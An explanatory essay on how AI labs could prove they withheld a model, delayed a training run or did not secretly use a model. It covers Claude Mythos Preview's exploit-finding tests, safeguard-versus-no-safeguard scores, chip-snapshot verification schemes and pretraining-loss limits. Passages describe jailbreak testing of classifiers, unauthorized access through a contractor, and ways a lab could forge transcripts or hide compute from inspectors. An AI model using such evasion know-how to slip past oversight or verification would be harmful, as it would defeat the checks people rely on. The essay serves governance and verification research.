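A supervised test can cover the dangerous capability itself. An outside evaluator chooses the tasks and watches the model attempt them. Ideally the tasks are new, because the model may have seen old ones in training. Readers have to trust the evaluator, but a government institute would gain far less than the lab from exaggerating what the model can do. For now, a lab can usually decide which evaluators see which models. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes removing that choice for models above a certain amount of training compute. A qualified third party would have to test them for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons,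 loss of control and automated research.

A lab can provide the strongest evidence short of release by giving selected users access. They can try the model on their own problems for weeks, and the lab would struggle to fake the capability for fifty organisations at once. But the lab still picks the users, and many of them will be its customers or investors, so the most useful testimony comes from people who gain nothing by praising the model.

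### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic offered all four kinds of evidence for Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and turn them into exploits, which are working attacks. The previous model, Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, on a test version that lacked some of the browser's defences.

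Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, that were to use the unreleased model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. Google might be a tough judge of the model because it sells competing ones, but both Google and Amazon have invested heavily in Anthropic.

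At least one group gained unauthorized access to the model. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that its members used a contractor's access and guessed where the model was located. They had reportedly been using it continuously since its release, though apparently not for cyberattacks.

#### What Anthropic published

Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) along with a risk report and the technical post by Carlini and colleagues. The post explains a few patched flaws in full. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Any programmer can compare that explanation with the code.

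But more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, and publishing those would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead posted hashes of 15 documents, including two browser exploits and a way past a smartphone's lock screen. It promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the hashes prove nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty".

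Fifteen hashes are also very few compared with the thousands of serious flaws that Anthropic claimed. In April, the main evidence for the rest came from contractors Anthropic had hired, who checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of them.

The hash scheme later grew into a public ledger. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had listed 7,349 entries, each with a hash of one finding. Before Anthropic reports a flaw, readers see only the hash and a date. After it sends the report, they also see the severity. When the disclosure period ends, they learn which software had the flaw and what kind it was. Withdrawn entries stay on the list with a label, so Anthropic can't quietly drop its mistakes. The dates are weaker evidence, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash.

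#### What outsiders found

About five months after the launch, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Of the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. The maintainers may have reasons to play down flaws in their own code, but they also know how people use it, and Anthropic wasn't paying them. Garrity also cites curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its lead developer received five findings from Mythos, and only one turned out to be a real vulnerability.

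By November, outside security firms working with Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed that 94% were real flaws. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported.

The security writer Bruce Schneier was harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), calling the project "a fantastic PR move" and saying it was simply untrue that Mythos found flaws better than other models. There is some evidence against him. Anthropic reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. However, Mozilla may also have looked harder the second time.

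Schneier's point matters less if the main advance was in exploiting flaws. Carlini and colleagues say that Opus 4.6, which was already on public sale, found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the new model's skill at building exploits as one of the main reasons for its limited release.

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reports testing the model on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, but got stuck on a simulated attack on an industrial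 control system. Neither simulated network had anyone defending it, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

This is the best public evidence that Anthropic was withholding a real capability in April. The institute designed the simulation, and one complete attack would have been enough to show that the model could carry one out.

#### How access widened

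Anthropic released the capability in steps. In an update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, but that no company yet had safeguards strong enough for a public release. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it offered access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries and repeated that such safeguards did not yet exist.

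A week later Anthropic announced that it had them. It put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June and gave its Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic kept literally to its April plan, since Mythos Preview itself never went on general sale, but it told customers that Mythos 5 was comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. In October it opened a programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

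### Why a score can mislead

A poor test can make a strong model look weak. Stein-Perlman (2025) gives examples in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. Meta reported that one of its models did badly on a set of hacking tests, but when other researchers ran the tests more carefully, the score on one group of them rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind recalculated a score for AI research ability to allow several attempts, which raised it from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

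The number of attempts can affect the success rate more than the choice of model does. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A lab could truthfully report either number. The 65% figure is closer to the truth for an attacker who can keep trying, while 10% is the right figure for a customer who needs the correct answer the first time.

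A limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, can hide ability in the same way, so failing a test under such a limit does not establish a model's ceiling. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens. A month later the institute tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the institute's finding that this version completed the company network attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial attack, which Mythos Preview had failed in April, in three of ten.

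Selective reporting can make a capability look stronger than it is. A lab can run many tests and publish only the best results, leave out the number of attempts, or remove defences that a real attacker would face. It can also test a model on problems whose answers were in the training data. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. This is one reason they concentrated on previously unknown flaws.

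A lab that wants to release a model benefits from low scores on dangerous tasks, so readers should ask whether it tested hard enough. High scores benefit a lab that claims to be holding a model back, because they make the sacrifice look larger, so readers should ask what it left out. In both cases, the results are easier to trust if the lab names the tests in advance and publishes every result with the number of attempts and the budget.

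#### With and without safeguards

A model's test scores can differ greatly with and without safeguards, even when both are reported honestly. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking and other dangerous subjects and pass them to an older model. When Anthropic set the classifiers to block such requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress on cyberattack tests. Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model sold without those safeguards, had what Anthropic called the strongest cyber capabilities in the world.

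Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should publish a model's results both with and without safeguards. The scores without safeguards show what an attacker could do after stealing the weights or getting round the protections, and the scores with safeguards show whether the protections work. If a model scores badly both times, it may simply be weak. If it does well without safeguards and refuses reliably with them, the lab may be able to sell access to it but should not publish the weights.

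The gap between the model's scores with and without safeguards measures how much capability the lab is withholding from customers. The score with safeguards can't show this on its own, because a model that refuses to help and a model that lacks the capability can both score zero.

Outsiders can seldom measure directly how much of a model's capability its safeguards withhold. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, had no access to models without safeguards, so they estimated knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% correctly. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with about half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%, so o1 withheld much more despite having similar knowledge.

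A score with safeguards is also weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do, unless the testers tried to bypass the safeguards. They did not try in the cyberattack tests on which Fable 5 made no progress. In separate trials, testers in a bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards for all types of request. The UK institute made progress towards one in brief initial testing.

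### Proof and secrecy

The more a lab shows, the more it may help its rivals. Political scientists have studied a similar problem between armed states. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) note that arming is expensive and that rival states would often do better to agree on limits and let each other check compliance. They argue that such deals are rare because monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating likely to come to light, but not so much that the monitoring side gains a military advantage.

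In their model, state B can secretly invest in arms while state A watches. If B stays closed and A relies on its own spying, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. B pays k to invest, and with probability λ the investment works and brings a gain of G over what B would get if A caught and punished it. The left side is what B risks. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race. B can lose it if the new arms become obvious, or if they fail to materialise but A detects the attempt, which happens with probability τ. The discount factor δ measures how much the states care about the next period compared with this one.

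Suppose S is 5, G is 30, k is 0.5, λ is 10% and δ is close to 1. The temptation is 0.1 × 30 − 0.5 = 2.5. The expected loss is 5 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), which reaches 2.5 only when τ is about 44%. If A's spies would catch only 20% of attempts, B has to admit inspectors before any deal can work. But the inspectors may also learn where B's bases are weak. If they learn enough, A will be tempted to break the deal and attack, so B has good reason to keep them out even if it has nothing to hide.

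Coe and Vaynman think this happened in Iraq after the Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow him, which made it look guilty. The most successful arms agreement between the world wars covered only large warships, which governments could count through ordinary espionage. Vaynman is a little more hopeful in her 2026 book, where she argues that political upheaval can make states more willing to reach agreements, and that some states that expect their rivals to deceive them accept intensive checks as a calculated risk.

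When a lab discloses evidence of a capability, the main danger to the lab is that rivals will copy it. In its April post on Mythos Preview, Anthropic described how it ran the search. It put each program in an isolated container, asked the model to rank the files by how likely they were to contain flaws, started with the most promising, and had another copy of the model check the results. Anthropic said that about a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning rather than training specifically for hacking. These details helped readers judge the claim, but competitors could also learn from them what to try, roughly what it would cost, and that they could expect it to work.

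Even a bare announcement would have helped rivals, because a company is more willing to fund a difficult project once it knows that someone else has succeeded. How much it helps depends on what rivals already expected. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the UK institute had estimated in February that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Competitors could see that models like Mythos were coming, so they probably learned more about the timing than about the direction from the announcement.

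A lab can give evidence of a capability by publishing results that others can check. A reader can verify a theorem from an unreleased model without seeing the weights, the data or the training method. But publishing reveals the theorem, and others may improve on it quickly. According to Fortnow, researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of OpenAI's.

### A ladder of disclosure

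A lab can choose how much to reveal and to whom, and it can reveal more as the danger passes. This is called staged disclosure.

| Rung | Who learns what | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed commitment | The public sees a hash; rivals learn almost nothing | Nothing until the lab opens the file, then that it had the contents by that date |
| Confidential report | A government or evaluator learns what the model can do | To the recipient, whatever it manages to verify; to everyone else, only that the recipient vouches for the lab |
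| Redacted public report | Everyone learns roughly what the model can do, and rivals learn that it is possible | What the lab will state on the record, plus any results that readers can check |
| Limited access | Selected users learn how the model performs on their own work | That the model exists and works, if some users are independent and free to publish |
| General release | Everyone can try the version on sale | What that version can do, though the lab is no longer holding it back |

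A confidential report is much more useful if the recipient can also run the model. Anthropic discussed Mythos Preview's abilities with US officials, but the public learned more from the UK institute, which ran its own tests and published the results.

A public report, redacted or not, depends heavily on the lab's care and honesty. Anthropic corrected a passage about its monitoring system three days after publishing *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its risk report on Mythos Preview. The company's testers had tried to defeat only one key component of the system, which readers could not have discovered for themselves.

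Limited access can prove more about a dangerous capability than general release can, although general release reveals the most overall. Millions of people could use Fable 5 without seeing what it can do with the cyber safeguards off, while Anthropic's partners could see that in Mythos 5 on the first day.

Anthropic's lattice-cryptography results of 30 November 2026 belong on more than one rung. Lattice cryptography protects data with hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions, and is meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model found the results, and Anthropic published them in four papers with machine-checked proofs. The mathematics is therefore in general release, but the model is only on the public-report rung because outsiders can't use it. The report still contains unusually strong evidence, because outsiders can check what the model produced.

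A panel of cryptographers seems to have reviewed the results confidentially before they were published. The panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) before the end of November, so its members had presumably read the papers in advance. They found that the main result, a faster quantum method for certain lattice problems, does not break the current US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. That made the proof much safer to publish.

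If the method had broken those standards, Anthropic would have had good reason to release only a sealed commitment or a confidential report until people had switched to something else. A separate set of discoveries about cryptography now in use is being withheld in roughly this way. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that these discoveries led US officials to urge a faster move to new encryption but remain unpublished, so the public has to take the officials' word for what was found.

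## Showing that a training run was delayed or never took place

To prove that it postponed a training run, a lab has to show that its chips were idle or used for something else, because it has no model, theorem or test score to offer as evidence.

A large training run is hard to hide because it occupies many chips for a long time and uses a lot of power. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, draws about 700 watts at full load, so 200,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, not counting cooling.

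### Counting operations

Engineers measure the size of a run in operations, the additions and multiplications that the chips carry out. They can estimate the number from the model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Engineers can also estimate the number from the hardware:

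operations ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. They lose the rest waiting for data and for each other.

Suppose a lab runs 200,000 chips at 40% utilisation, and each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100. In 42 days, the chips do about 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to train a model with a trillion parameters on about 48 trillion tokens.

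Suppose the lab says that it trained no new model in those 42 days, and its records account for 95% of what the chips could have done. The missing 5% is about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so the lab could have trained such a model with the computation missing from its records. The training run would be small by current standards, a little below outside estimates for GPT-4, but labs now get much more capability out of the same number of operations.

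A lab that declares every chip can still understate how much computation it did. If it reports 35% utilisation but achieves 40%, it has about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to spare. A checker can catch some of this by comparing the operations implied by the declared model's size and data with the operations the chips assigned to it could have done. If the first figure is 1.2 × 10²⁶ and the second is more than twice that, the lab should be able to point to the failed runs, restarts or repairs that account for the difference.

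### Chips that keep a record

The same chips can train a permitted model or a forbidden one, so counting them doesn't reveal what they did. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a scheme to find out. A lab would show that it did not carry out a forbidden run partly by proving which runs it did carry out. The scheme works like this:

1. An international group of governments keeps a directory of who owns each AI chip. It can count the chips at the source, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make them.
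2. Each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, interrupts the chip at random moments and copies the model weights in its memory. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each snapshot contains only a fragment. The lab stores the snapshot, and the chip keeps a hash of it that the lab can't alter.
3. For every run, the lab keeps a training transcript, which consists of the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and checkpoints saved along the way. At first it gives the inspectors only hashes of the transcript.
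4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the directory. They confirm each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. The lab says which transcript each snapshot came from. On a sealed cluster of chips that both sides trust, checkers load one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next, and see whether they get nearly the same weights.
6. If the transcript holds up, the checkers use it to see whether the run broke the rules.

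The snapshots must be taken at random times, because a lab that knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The checkers re-run only a few segments of the training, because repeating all of it would take as much compute as the original run. They have to accept a close match rather than an exact one, because tiny hardware errors make even identical runs produce slightly different weights.

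A lab could use such a system to prove a delay. If it says that it began pretraining its next model on 5 January, all the snapshots from November and December should match transcripts of other work. The lab could try to cheat by starting in November under another name and using the half-trained model as the starting point for the official run. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to begin from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed, which a checker can reproduce. The transcript then has to cover all of the training, so the checker can compare the total computation with what the declared chips could have done since 5 January. If 200,000 chips like those in the example had supposedly completed 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations by 26 January, either the run began before 5 January or the lab had chips it hadn't declared.

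### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors don't need to visit every chip, because they only have to find one that took part in a hidden run. If the run used a fraction f of the chips, the chance that s randomly chosen chips all missed it is (1 − f)ˢ. To have a probability p of touching at least one, they need

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)

If a run used 5% of a lab's chips, inspectors would need to check 59 randomly chosen chips (ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4) for a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used. If it used 1%, they would need to check 299. The number depends on the fraction of chips used and very little on the total, so 59 inspections are enough for a 5% run whether the lab owns 20,000 chips or two million. But a lab with two million chips could fit the same run into a much smaller fraction of them.

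Inspecting a chip that took part in the run helps only if the chip logged a snapshot during it. Shavit therefore multiplies f by the chance that the chip logged at least one, which is 1 − e^(−rt), where r is the average number of snapshots the chip logs per day and t is the number of days it worked on the run. With one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that worked on the run for all 42 days has a 98.5% chance of having logged one, and the inspectors need to check 60 chips instead of 59.

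However, if the rule limits the size of a run, a snapshot from before the limit was reached doesn't show a breach, because the lab could have stopped there. Shavit therefore only tries to guarantee catching runs of at least twice the limit. If only snapshots from the last 21 of the 42 days count, the number of inspections rises to 67.

Large training runs take far fewer inspections to detect than small ones. Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, if all the chips were H100s.

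| Size of the run, in operations | Inspections a year for 100,000 chips | Inspections a year for 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3, 2020) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ (Google's PaLM, 2022) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit also estimated that watching for training runs of 10²⁵ operations anywhere on earth would take about 232,000 inspections a year, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspectors would have to grow as the world's stock of chips grows.

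### Faking a transcript

The scheme fails if a lab can forge a convincing transcript. The idea of re-running segments comes from earlier work on "proof of learning", which was meant to settle who had trained a model, and other researchers soon found ways to fool it. A lab hiding a run is harder to guard against than a thief claiming someone else's model, because it has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to use more computing power on the forgery than it used on the run.

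*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces two defences. The first lets a lab prove that it fixed its random seed before training began, so that it can't search afterwards for a seed that fits a false transcript. The second relies on the fact that, for a short time after training on a passage, a model predicts that passage unusually well. A checker can test a checkpoint on the data that, according to the transcript, the model had just trained on. If the lab trained on a stolen database or hacking code but listed children's stories in the transcript, the model won't be unusually good at predicting the stories.

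In experiments, these checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including every known attack on proof of learning. Someone may still find a new attack that gets past them, and Shavit concedes that methods of this kind have no proof of security. But he points out that inspectors have an advantage, because a lab has to commit to its transcript before it knows which tests they will use, and they can keep some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

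Reinforcement learning runs are harder to verify than pretraining runs. A lab can fix the order of its pretraining data on the first day and publish a hash of it, but in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its own training data, so the lab has no complete data set to commit to in advance.

Labs could begin without waiting for a treaty. Shavit suggests that they publish hashes of the transcripts of their large runs and let others help check them. This would show whether the method works at full scale, which outsiders would want to know before relying on it, but it wouldn't prove that a lab had no other runs.

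### What is ready to use

Most of the hardware needed to show that a training run was delayed or never took place doesn't exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates weight logging on individual chips as moderately feasible and one to five years away, and suggests trying it on existing chips in the meantime. It gives a more confident assessment of partial re-running, which can verify practically every property of a run if the operator gives the full transcript to a data centre that both sides trust.

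*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic. It surveys international proposals that include chip registries, operating limits built into the hardware, and a "Global Compute Pause Button". It finds that they all depend on tools nobody has yet built to the standard a treaty would need, such as on-chip meters and cryptographic proof that a run followed the rules. Many plans already exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international agreements and notes that a single source lists up to a hundred policies.

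Power meters and network monitors are simpler, and a checker can use them without access to the model. A site that drew no more than 20 megawatts throughout December could have kept at most about 29,000 H100s at full power, whatever its owner claims. The pattern of use also helps distinguish pretraining from serving customers. In pretraining, thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls together and traffic between them is heavy. When a lab serves customers, the chips handle many separate requests, and the load follows the working day.

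Sorting workloads this way is unreliable if a lab wants to cheat. The lab can run pointless calculations to smooth out its power use, or disguise reinforcement learning as customer traffic, since chips spend much of their time generating text both in reinforcement learning and when serving customers. Even a chip's own firmware can't easily distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation. Shavit therefore expects that inspectors would have to exempt some chips at first and could vouch only for the rest.

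Cost will also affect what labs accept. Each checkpoint may take terabytes, and the lab has to keep them all until inspectors have finished. Chips pause whenever they take a snapshot, and other chips in the run may wait for them. Shavit thinks labs would tolerate a 1% addition to the cost of training much more readily than 20%. He also notes that very strict inspection has sometimes made countries less willing to comply with arms agreements.

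### Where a run could hide

Random inspection covers only the chips in the directory, so the completeness problem remains. By 2023, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features the scheme needs, and governments may be unable to find some of them. A lab with 10,000 unlisted chips of the kind in the worked example could do the 1.5 × 10²⁵-operation run, and inspectors could examine all 200,000 listed chips without finding evidence of it.

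Rented chips are a more ordinary difficulty. Anthropic, for example, trains models on chips that belong to Amazon and Google. A directory of owners would list those chips under the cloud companies, so a checker would also need to know who rented them and when. But renting also helps the checker, because the cloud provider has its own bills and usage records. To hide a run, the lab would have to rent under another name or get the provider to falsify those records. If the chips are abroad, the checker may need a foreign government's help to see the records.

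Several owners could also share a run. If five companies of equal size each lent 1% of their chips, an inspector who visited only one of them would need the 299 inspections from the earlier calculation to have a 95% chance of finding any sign of the run. Shavit proposes treating all owners as a single owner and sampling from everyone's chips. That takes far more inspections and would probably be practical only for the largest runs.

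Splitting a run over time helps a cheater less. A lab could report one long run as a series of short ones, each starting from where the last stopped, but the rule about random starting weights would expose this. The lab could also use fewer chips for longer. Inspectors would then have more chances to pick each chip, and Shavit calculates that the lab's chance of escaping detection would rise by less than 5%.

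### Progress during a pause

Even a genuine pause that outsiders can verify may not slow AI down very much. Lifland reports a model in which delaying a pretraining run by six weeks, as Anthropic did, while continuing other research delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Even if the true figure were a week, it would be far less than six weeks, because a lab can use the pause to improve its algorithms, do more reinforcement learning on its existing models and run small experiments.

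Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help very little in small runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A lab confined to small runs might dismiss or overlook such a method. But Davidson doubts that this dependence on scale would greatly slow AI research done by AI systems. A pause that applies only to the next frontier run would also still allow some fairly large tests.

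The stock of chips can also keep growing during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to stop frontier development and watch each other for secret advances. As each country adds chips, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other side less time to respond. In one of the paper's examples, the agreement can hold for 18.9 months. In the worked example above, a lab that doubled its chips to 400,000 during the pause could do the 42-day run in 21 days. Inspectors who came once a month could miss the run until it was over.

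One response is to cap the total computing power a company uses for AI research. Lifland prefers such caps to blocking models that reach certain capabilities before adequate safety measures exist. A cap would cover pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments together, so a lab would gain nothing by splitting a large run into small ones or moving chips between kinds of research. It also wouldn't require anyone to judge whether a particular model was dangerous.

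A cap on research computing would require someone to distinguish research from everything else, however. If the lab with 200,000 chips may use 40,000 for research, the checker has to establish that the other 160,000 are serving customers. Generating text takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the checker can estimate how many chips the lab's paid traffic needs and ask what the others are doing. Some uses would be hard to classify. If an engineer asks Claude to write code for the next training run, the computation looks exactly like a customer's request, and a cap that excluded such use would miss a large and growing part of AI research.

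Better algorithms also weaken a cap over time. If a lab learns to train the same model with half the operations, a fixed cap allows twice as much progress. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who thinks pretraining loss would be a better basis for limits than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient algorithms.

Some proposals would restrict the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such restrictions. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and few people can currently advance the frontier, so governments would have a limited number of places and people to watch. If AI automates much of the research, as the paper predicts, a government would learn less by tracking experts, but more of the work would have to run on chips it could inspect.

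### OpenAI's loss record

Inspectors who can't see everything a lab does may still be able to see whether its models are improving. OpenAI made this partly possible on 22 November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5, to support Pachocki's proposal for common limits.

OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, so a lower loss means better predictions.

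刘 reported a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. The summary in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) adds that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that OpenAI expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%. That probability is about 47% at a loss of 0.76 and about 50% at 0.69.

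Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is fairly uncertain because it depends on how one fits the lines. METR gives a range of roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

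The cause of the break is also in dispute. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the graph may come from OpenAI's method of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can change the loss without any change in ability.

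#### Could a loss curve prove a slowdown?

OpenAI's record shows why a flat loss curve is poor evidence of restraint. Mowshowitz observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. OpenAI released much stronger models throughout that period, and nearly all of the gains came from the stages after pretraining. Someone who saw only the loss values might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had paused.

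凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures on the gap between loss and capability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of overall capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

A lab can also make its loss look worse on purpose. Kaplan thinks that changes in training could raise the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the whimsical example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which they say a lab could surely build. It would do badly on ordinary text wherever a Z came up, so an inspector who looked only at its loss would underrate it. They still favour a limit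 on loss as one part of a larger system, though they think other ways of slowing development would work better.

Comparing labs is even harder. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. But the two companies used different data, and METR warns against comparing the curves directly. The acceleration also did not appear in the Epoch index or in METR's own index of capabilities. According to Techkoll, METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use the text they generate while working on a problem. Improving at this can raise benchmark scores even when the loss barely changes.

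A short delay would be almost impossible to see in such a series. At the recent rate of 0.156 a year, a 42-day delay corresponds to a difference in loss of about 0.018, less than a quarter of the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI's chart has only 13 models in about four years, about one every four months, so a six-week delay would be hard to tell from the normal gaps between models. A full year without a lower loss would be noticeable, but outsiders would still have to work out whether the lab had held back, failed, or concentrated on reinforcement learning.

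More published data from the lab could narrow this down. Raschka would like to see the same graph with the number of training operations on the horizontal axis. If the loss stayed flat while operations rose, the lab was probably trying to improve and failing. If both stayed flat and the lab's chips were accounted for, restraint would be a much better explanation. The start and end dates of each run would also help, because OpenAI's chart dates models by release or evaluation, which can come months after training. An outside evaluator could also keep a private test set and measure every model on it, including unreleased ones.

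Even then, the curve might not show what a pause had achieved. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) relays Anthropic's warning that labs under a pretraining limit could use the time to find better ways to train. If they succeeded, the first model after the pause might fall exactly on the old trend.

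## Showing that the model was not secretly served or used

Chip counts are much less useful after a lab has trained a model, because running the model takes far less computing power than training it. A checker then needs to know where the weights ran and who used them.

### Customers, partners and staff

A lab would struggle to sell a withheld model to the public in secret, because many users would notice the improvement and some run benchmarks on every new product. But the lab could secretly send a small share of its traffic to the withheld model, and few of the affected users would suspect it.

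When a lab gives selected partners access to a model, there are contracts, invoices and witnesses outside the company. This evidence shows who was supposed to have access, which may differ from who actually had it. For example, the group that reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access was not on Anthropic's list of partners.

Internal deployment is the hardest for outsiders to detect because it involves no customers or invoices, and everyone who sees the model work is paid by the company. In August, Anthropic disclosed in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that an unreleased research version of Claude had improved a longstanding result related to the Riemann hypothesis. Outsiders learned that staff were using this model because Anthropic chose to publish the result.

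Internal use threatens rivals most, because the lab could be using the model to speed up work on its successor. SiliconANGLE reports that an internal Anthropic research model translated Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. Mathematicians had expected the job to take several years. The model started several dozen agents, copies of itself that work with little supervision, and finished in 11 days.

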